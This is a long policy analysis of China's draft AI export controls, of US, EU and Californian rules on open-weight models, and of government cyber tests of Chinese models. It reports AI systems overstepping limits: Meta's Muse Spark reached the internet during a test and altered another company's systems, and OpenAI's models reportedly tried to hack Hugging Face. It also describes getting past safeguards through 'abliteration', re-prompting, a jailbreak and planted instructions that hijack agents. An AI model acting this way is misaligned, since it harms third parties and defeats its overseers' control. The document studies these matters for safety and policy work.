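The draft would also restrict exports based on a model's training data. Companies could not export large models trained on core data, which Colville describes as data whose leak could pose a particularly serious threat to political security, the economy or social order. They would need a licence to export models trained on important data, a broader category whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

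These rules would apply whatever the model's size. The Straits Times' Bloomberg article from the day of the announcement combines the tests, so a model would need important data and either two trillion parameters or a high ranking. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the tests as separate, which matters a good deal to a small company whose model was trained on hospital or mapping records.

The rule can apply even if the training data stays in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of a company that trains a model on important data in China and sends only the weights abroad. The company may still need a licence, presumably because a model can retain some of what it learned.

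Models trained on important data can escape the requirement in two ways. One is to use only data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other is to keep important data to no more than 0.1 per cent of the total. The company must then also take security measures, make sure that the model doesn't reproduce the important data, and show that this data didn't substantially improve core research in the relevant field. Of the 40 trillion tokens mentioned above, 0.1 per cent would be 40 billion, which is still a lot of text. Foreign buyers would find it hard to check any of this without seeing the training data.

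### What would need a licence and what would not

How a model reaches people abroad matters as much as what it can do. The Commerce Ministry's published answers, which the Chinese technology site ITHome reprinted, and a guide from The National Law Review (2026) give this picture of the proposed rules for a model on the list:

| How the model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The weights are already public | No licence |
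| People use it through an API, app or website | No licence |
| A "lightweight" version runs on the user's own device | No licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence if the risks are fairly controllable |
| The developer gives the weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
| Any export of a model trained on core data | Ban |

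The first and fourth rows are easy to confuse. A model that is already public needs no licence, but The National Law Review points out that a first release doesn't count as already public. The control therefore applies once, just before the weights go online. ChinaTalk noted that the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

API access is simplest when the servers are in China. If Alibaba copied a listed model to its own data centre in Frankfurt to give customers there faster service, it would be exporting the weights to itself and would need at least an automatic licence. If it gave unpublished weights to an American cloud company, it would need an ordinary licence, which takes longer to get. Under China's existing rules for restricted technologies, a company must get a letter of intent from the authorities before it starts serious negotiations,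 and then a licence before the contract takes effect.

Automatic licensing should be much quicker. The ministry's phrase for it, *jibao jichu* (即报即出), means roughly "report and export at once". Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* explains that exports could proceed upon registration. But Colville found no established procedure for automatic technology licences. China has used automatic licences for imports of goods since 2004, and those usually take ten working days. A similar two-week wait would be little more than a nuisance for a company trying to release a model before its rivals.

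### Registration since October

One part of Announcement 48 is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. They must do so if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or come under the control of a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

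ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a registration system like this one, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it makes its final decision. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. The rule on changes of control would also cover cases like Manus, the start-up that moved to Singapore before Meta bought it, so companies could no longer escape Chinese rules by moving abroad.

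On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration, along with the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use. Both The Business Times and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* called this an approval. The word may be too strong, since The National Law Review describes registration as a filing made before export. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

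The post didn't identify the technology either. In DeepSeek's case it may have been DeepInfer, a system for running AI models more efficiently, which DeepSeek had open-sourced two days earlier. DeepInfer isn't a model, but the draft covers methods for running leading models faster, so Colville had wondered whether DeepSeek would need a licence for it. If DeepInfer was what DeepSeek registered, the process took four days at most.

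The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the final list does not appear to have come out by 5 December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December by the South Korean law firm Yulchon, describes the scope as still to be determined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also describes a proposal. Both notes may have been written some weeks before they were posted, but a final list would have been major news for the AI industry.

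### The promise to WAICO members

In the same published answers, the Commerce Ministry promised "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need from one another for capacity building, sharing technology or writing rules together. The ministry hasn't explained what the extra help would be.

The promise could matter only for technology that companies don't publish, since anyone can download published weights. For example, if Kenya's government wanted Alibaba to install an unreleased model in a national data centre, Alibaba would normally need a licence, and Kenya's membership might speed that up. The promise would matter more if Chinese companies kept more of their best models closed.

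China offers easier terms to members of WAICO, an organisation it leads, which also suggests that preventing misuse is not the main purpose of its controls. If misuse were Beijing's main worry, it would probably offer those terms to countries that protect model weights well or test the models they receive. China could still ask members for safeguards in return, and WAICO could usefully organise this, but there is no sign of that yet.

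### Paperwork or a switch

Chinese officials and state media present Announcement 48 as routine. The ministry calls it a normal part of managing trade in technology and says it is not directed at any country. The account Yuyuan Tantian says AI companies can continue their commercial work "as usual". 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports that the account also noted that the ministry gave more detail on what it would leave alone than on what it would control. The trade scholar Cui Fan points out in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the United States, the European Union and Japan regularly manage their own technology exports. But another expert in the same article calls the AI entries a new measure against the spread of technology.

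Some outside analysts think Beijing could restrict the release of open models later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, writes that Beijing isn't stopping the outflow now but "is making clear that it can". Colville thinks the current priority is monitoring, but he warns that the ministries could use the licences to delay, block or redirect releases. His precedent is rare earths. In April 2025 China required licences to export some of them, and the ministry processed the applications so slowly that supplies around the world broke down. Those were ordinary licences, however, and the ministry has not so far used automatic ones to disrupt trade.

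Beijing could already stop a release by telling the company not to go ahead, so the switch would not be entirely new. The draft would give officials advance notice of releases and a legal reason to refuse them. It would also let them hold up a release by delaying their decision, which would be quieter than a ban.

Cutting off access to open-weight models would not work as it did for rare earths. A car factory that runs out of rare-earth magnets has to stop, but customers could keep using the models they already have, because Beijing could withhold only new ones. That would still hurt customers who had counted on regular improvements, but they would have time to move to another supplier and might not come back.

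The evidence so far favours the view that the rule is paperwork. Two well-known companies completed the process within a week, open releases have continued, and the ministry has offered automatic licences to the companies it could most easily have restricted. But the two views differ mainly on how Beijing will behave in future, and the final text will be better evidence of that than the draft. If the ministry has to answer within a fixed number of days and can refuse only on listed grounds, companies can plan their releases around the rule. If the conditions for an automatic licence stay vague, officials will be able to hold up any release.

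### How companies have reacted

Some companies have changed their behaviour before the list is final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

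The draft is probably only part of the reason. Alibaba may also want more people to pay for its best model. Companies had reason to worry about misuse too, since the security firm CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that the cyber abilities of AI models, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. It released the weights two months before the draft, but after the ministry's meetings with the company.

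Weakening a model's cyber skills before release also weakens the copies that people download, which a licence can't do. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks that leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't a complete solution.

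## How the United States and the European Union treat open-weight models

Beijing's draft export controls would require a Chinese company to get an automatic licence before publishing the weights of a leading model. American companies need no federal permission to publish weights, and the Trump administration has excluded open-weight models even from its voluntary testing scheme. In the European Union, a company that publishes a very large model must test it for severe risks and can be fined if it doesn't. The West therefore has no single policy on open weights that China could join or reject.

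### American policy before 2026

In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, weighed three approaches to powerful models with widely available weights. The government could restrict them, keep studying them and prepare to act, or accept and promote openness. The agency recommended the second approach, with no restrictions for the time being. It warned that under this approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after models with the dangerous capability were already out, which would be too late for models with open weights.

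In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued export controls on model weights. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to any country, and officials would normally refuse, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained abroad with American chip technology. But it applied only to closed models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains, so a company would not have needed a licence to publish its weights openly.

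That makes more sense as a way to keep American secrets from rivals than as a way to prevent misuse, because published weights are no longer secret and American export law generally doesn't cover published information.

No company ever had to apply for a licence under the rule. It gave companies 120 days to prepare, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before that period ended. ChinaTalk describes the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

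Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan backed open models outright, though it left each developer free to decide whether to publish. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* describes this as a shift for the United States and notes that China's action plan also calls for open models. Each government wants the world to build on its own country's models. The American plan supported open models partly because they could become global standards, an argument similar to Zhang Huibin's in China about using technology to spread rules.

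### The June 2026 order and the controls on two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of the most capable models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) instructs officials to develop a classified test of how capable a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials. The scheme doesn't include tests for help with biological weapons or for loss of control. The order also rules out using the scheme as a basis for mandatory licences to develop, publish or release a model.

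Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by another route, sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

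Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The report made the White House worry about China's access to the model, according to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, previously known security holes, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence against its claim. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the lack of a transparent process.

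The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. The department also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers think it doesn't have that power yet. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued.

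China's draft would not require a licence for this kind of access. Chinese officials mainly want to stop foreigners from getting unpublished weights, while the Americans in June also wanted to stop foreigners from using the models at all.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models after his department had evaluated "the diversion risks", according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026). Access returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". Other agencies had not reviewed the June letter before it was sent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no such review was needed,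 S&P Global (2026) reported.

OpenAI, meanwhile, was limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of companies at the government's request. Critics on the right and the left concluded that the voluntary scheme was really a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) did so after the scheme's details were settled in August. They have a point, because companies now know what may happen if they refuse to cooperate.

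### Why the American tests leave out open weights

On 4 August, administration officials told AI companies that the tests would not apply to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials also said they were considering extending the tests to open models, but no extension appears to have followed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the framework.

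Tech Brew suggests one possible reason, which is that a safety review would achieve little if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. That is a weak reason for this scheme, because the order calls for testing what a model *can* do, which doesn't depend on its safeguards. The government can also test an open model after release without asking the developer, but by then it has lost the 30 days it could have used to warn hospitals and power companies.

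Lobbying probably mattered too. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs). Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies campaigned against such restrictions, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, credits the exemption partly to that campaign. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a mistake, but doesn't see why that should exempt them from testing.

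His best example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's mistake let its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the exemption, that version would face less government scrutiny than the closed one, even though Meta could never withdraw it. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their weights if they want to avoid a review.

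### The House report on Chinese models

Congress has paid more attention to the Chinese models that American companies download. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published the results of a seven-month inquiry. The April announcement of the inquiry, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models and selling the results without the original safeguards.

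The main usage figure comes from the model-routing service OpenRouter, where 60 per cent of American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. The chairmen caution that the 60 per cent figure may be far too low, because it leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. It could also be too high, since people who use a service for comparing models probably care more about price than the average customer.

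The chairmen looked closely at three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the food-delivery company DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX now owns, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. All three chose models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

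The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. The recommendations would not restrict most private use. Federal civilian agencies already have to keep DeepSeek off their systems under an order that became public in October.

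Uren finds the evidence of danger "a bit handwavy". The chairmen say that ordinary security checks might miss problems in a Chinese model, but the same is true of any model. DoorDash told the chairmen that it treats whatever a model produces as untrusted, which is sensible wherever the model was made. The chairmen are more convincing about dependence on Chinese models. American open models aren't as good as the Chinese ones, so companies that want open weights have little choice.

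The chairmen therefore also propose a national programme to build better American open models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to the outputs of closed American models for training. If it worked, Americans would depend less on China. But there would also be more capable open models, which would increase the risk of someone misusing published weights unless the shared testing came with a rule about what not to publish.

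A broader ban looks unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a ban on freely available models could violate the constitutional protection of free speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* argues that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. An August commentary from CNAS (2026) rejects both a ban and complacency, and recommends acting directly against China's AI developers instead. Political pressure may be enough to make some companies stop using Chinese models. Cursor told the committees that it would look into phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

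### California's SB 53

California is stricter than the federal government about open models. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk traces this threshold to an executive order Biden signed in 2023. Developers covered by the law must publish certain information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which under the law include a model evading its developer's control.

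These duties still apply when a developer publishes the weights. But the law sets no maximum level of risk, so the state can't use it to stop a release it considers too dangerous. The law also has little effect on Chinese developers for now, because their released models are thought to be below the threshold.

### The European Union's relief for open models and where it ends

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based (text of the Act in Osborne Clarke, 2026). DeepSeek therefore has the same duties as France's Mistral.

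Most developers have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The law exempts developers that publish under a free and open-source licence because publication already reveals much of the same information, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to make a separate deal. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 might not qualify, even though anyone can download the model.

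The relief ends once a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means it is capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. Open documentation helps people understand such a model but doesn't make it less dangerous. The law's preamble says early notice to regulators is especially important for large models that a company plans to publish, because compliance is harder to ensure after release.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure Digital4Planet also gives. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold that are.

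This threshold is only a tenth of California's, and the difference matters a great deal for Chinese models. The rule of thumb gave about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, just 3 per cent below the European threshold. Training on one trillion more tokens, in addition to the 33 trillion DeepSeek used, would have taken it to the line:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (34 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The rule of thumb also leaves out later stages of training, which the EU counts, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably above the threshold. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, are certainly above it.

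Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Protection against theft has little value for weights that are already public, but evaluation can still be useful if the developer does it before release.

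These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The EU amended the law in July 2026 and postponed its rules on high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, until December 2027 or later. The duties for general-purpose models stayed largely the same, according to a guide from CMS (2026).

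The law has at least two weak points for open weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who make an open model more dangerous would usually have no duties under this part of the law. The other weak point is enforcement. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but a Chinese start-up with no European office may not take that threat very seriously. The Commission can order a company to withdraw its model from the market, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

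### The three governments compared

| | United States (federal) | European Union | China (October draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | Skill at cyberattacks; in June 2026, officials' judgement of two models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Compute, size, world ranking or sensitive data |
| Treatment of open release | Exempt from testing | Less paperwork, until the model poses systemic risk | Automatic licence for the first release |
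| Harm feared | Cyberattacks, and access by rival states | Severe harm to health, safety, rights or society, including loss of control | Loss of valuable technology, threats to state security |
| Who decides | NSA director and commerce secretary | European Commission | Commerce and science ministries |

An open model trained with 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the earlier estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, would be subject to the EU's full set of safety duties. In China, its first release would need an automatic licence. The American government would not test it under the framework, and it would be too small for California's law to apply.

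The United States, the EU and China all treat open release more leniently than other ways of sharing a model, at least up to a point. The EU sets that point very roughly by how dangerous the model might be, and China sets it mostly by how valuable the model is. The US federal exemption has no published upper limit, although the Commerce Department showed in June that it can quickly improvise one for a closed model.

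The EU's approach is closest to what an international safety body would need, because it covers both domestic and foreign developers and treats loss of control as a danger. But the EU also has less to lose from being strict, because it has few companies near the frontier and most of the burden falls on American and Chinese ones.

### Models as national assets

In 2026 the United States and China both began to treat their strongest models as national assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump's June order presents AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. The letter to Anthropic relied partly on rules meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. ChinaTalk classes China's controls on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property, and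 quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi called such protection a matter of national security.

These controls are aimed at foreigners, while a safety body would worry about what a model could do in anyone's hands, including those of the country that built it. The June letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. China's draft does not restrict use inside China. Neither approach would stop a criminal at home or a model that escapes from its developer.

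The two kinds of reason sometimes lead to the same decision. A model that is very good at finding security holes is useful to a rival's spies and to ordinary criminals, so withholding it could protect against both.

But treating models as assets makes it harder for governments to test them together. The American test of cyber skills is classified. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's launch, but most of the institute's staff are presumably not American. Under the June letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them continue, even though Britain is a close ally.

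## The risks of releasing capable weights, and what tests of Chinese models show

To choose sensibly between these policies, governments need to know how much more harm people can do with published weights than they could without them. Most of the public evidence concerns cyberattacks. In government tests, the best Chinese open models trail the best closed American ones by several months. Criminals and spies already use open models, though mostly for attacks that ordinary security would stop. There is much less public evidence about biological weapons, where a single successful attack could do far more damage.

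### What release removes

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up monitoring, account bans, recall and any classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers). The only safeguard that comes with every copy is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by UK AISI, describes the loss of the other safeguards as permanent.

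Refusals are also easy to get around. In a technique called abliteration, someone finds the pattern inside the network that produces refusals and edits the weights to remove it. CAISI therefore treats its tests of an open model's refusals as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Often no editing is needed. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

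### What release adds

Outsiders can examine a published model without its maker's permission. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and ran them on its own servers, so neither company could block the tests or supply a better-behaved version. Chinese testers can't do this with the best American models.

Open models are also useful for defence. When OpenAI's models tried to hack into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack, The Decoder reported. A company under attack can run such a model on its own records without sending them to anyone else.

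Independence from a single supplier looked more valuable after June, when a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build such models, so they have to rely on someone else's weights or servers. Even well-funded American start-ups often choose open weights. About 80 per cent of the companies backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly run on Chinese open models, according to the notes to a July episode of the Sinica Podcast.

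### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

CAISI has published at least four evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their work. With a common jailbreak, that model also answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISI.)

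These two results are a poor measure of the danger to the rest of the world. A model that is easy to hijack mainly endangers the company using it, and the jailbreak figure matters less for an open model because anyone can remove its refusals. Hacking skill matters more, and the early Chinese models were well behind on it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, solved 40 per cent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark called Cybench, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. CAISI considered the Kimi model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

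DeepSeek V4-Pro did better in the spring of 2026, but not as well as DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested. Those put it level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, and two of them used non-public tasks, whose answers the model was unlikely to have seen in training.

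To combine results from different subjects, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the method assumes that:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI publishes, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points:

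10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were therefore about 14 times better. On a task that V4-Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. This is an average, and the gap varied widely between subjects. V4-Pro was almost level in mathematics, but on a set of difficult hacking puzzles CAISI estimated its score at 32 per cent, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

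GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open model at the time. It refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security hole), it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI didn't score whether the answers were correct, so the test can't show whether they would help anyone make a weapon.

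### Can a rival government's tests be trusted?

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China and restricts its access to chips. Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that its first report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also measures how often Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points, which is a reasonable test of influence but has little to do with safety. American officials can use almost any result, because they can present a weak Chinese model as evidence that America is winning and a strong one as a threat.

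The results don't look rigged. CAISI reproduced some of the developers' own scores to make sure it was running the models properly. It also reported that V4-Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open models. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks, but Chinese laboratories can't check the private ones. One of these is CAISI's software test PortBench, on which V4-Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

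### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before its weights were public. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot uploaded the full weights four days later, according to Cheung and Wang.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent security holes in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The most powerful exploits allow arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

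Shen (2026) reports the average ExploitBench score for the leading American models in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

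Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through it. The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

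The capability tests ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison does not show how much help a criminal could get from each model. K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards, even on the hosted version. Someone with bad intentions might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request.

### How far open models trail closed ones

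Testers measure the lag by finding an earlier closed model that did about as well as the open one and counting the months between the two releases. The measured lag depends on the task.

| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
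| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The latest figure for the gap in cyber skills is four to seven months, down from the six to ten months UK AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

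The gap between open and closed models may not keep narrowing. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. If the lag had stayed at four to seven months, open models would have matched them between August and November. The July results for K3 were far below that level, and neither institute appears to have published a similar test of a newer open model.

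The gap in general ability may now be very small. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 4 November. But Qian wrote in December, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that evaluations over the past year had consistently put Chinese models months behind.

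China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot limited K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. If more companies do the same with their models, open models could catch up in general ability but stay behind in hacking. A single figure for the gap would then be misleading, and testers would have to measure each dangerous skill separately.

The lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. The organisations that Anthropic trusted with Mythos could use it to find and fix security holes in their own systems before anyone published a model that could find the same ones. But a patch protects only the organisations that install it, and many are slow to do so. The lag is much too short to prepare for biological weapons if Amodei is right that a defence would take years. UK AISI warns that its cyber results do not show how long the lag is in other fields.

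UK AISI's figures also weaken the argument that most people can't afford to misuse a large open model. A long attempt at the simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices for using the models on their servers. An attacker can rent a model by the token, so only someone who wants to run it privately needs to spend millions of dollars on hardware. A hosting company can ban attackers, but if the weights are open, attackers can look for another host that doesn't check.

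### Misuse so far

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combine programs that security professionals developed to test networks with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The research firm Infrawatch found such programs running on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, though some of those machines may belong to legitimate testers.

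Governments use open models for hacking too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work instead of building their own. This is stronger evidence about open weights, because retraining a model freely is hard without its weights. CrowdStrike's report on attacks in 14 countries named DeepSeek's model, but the hackers may have had other models that would have worked as well.

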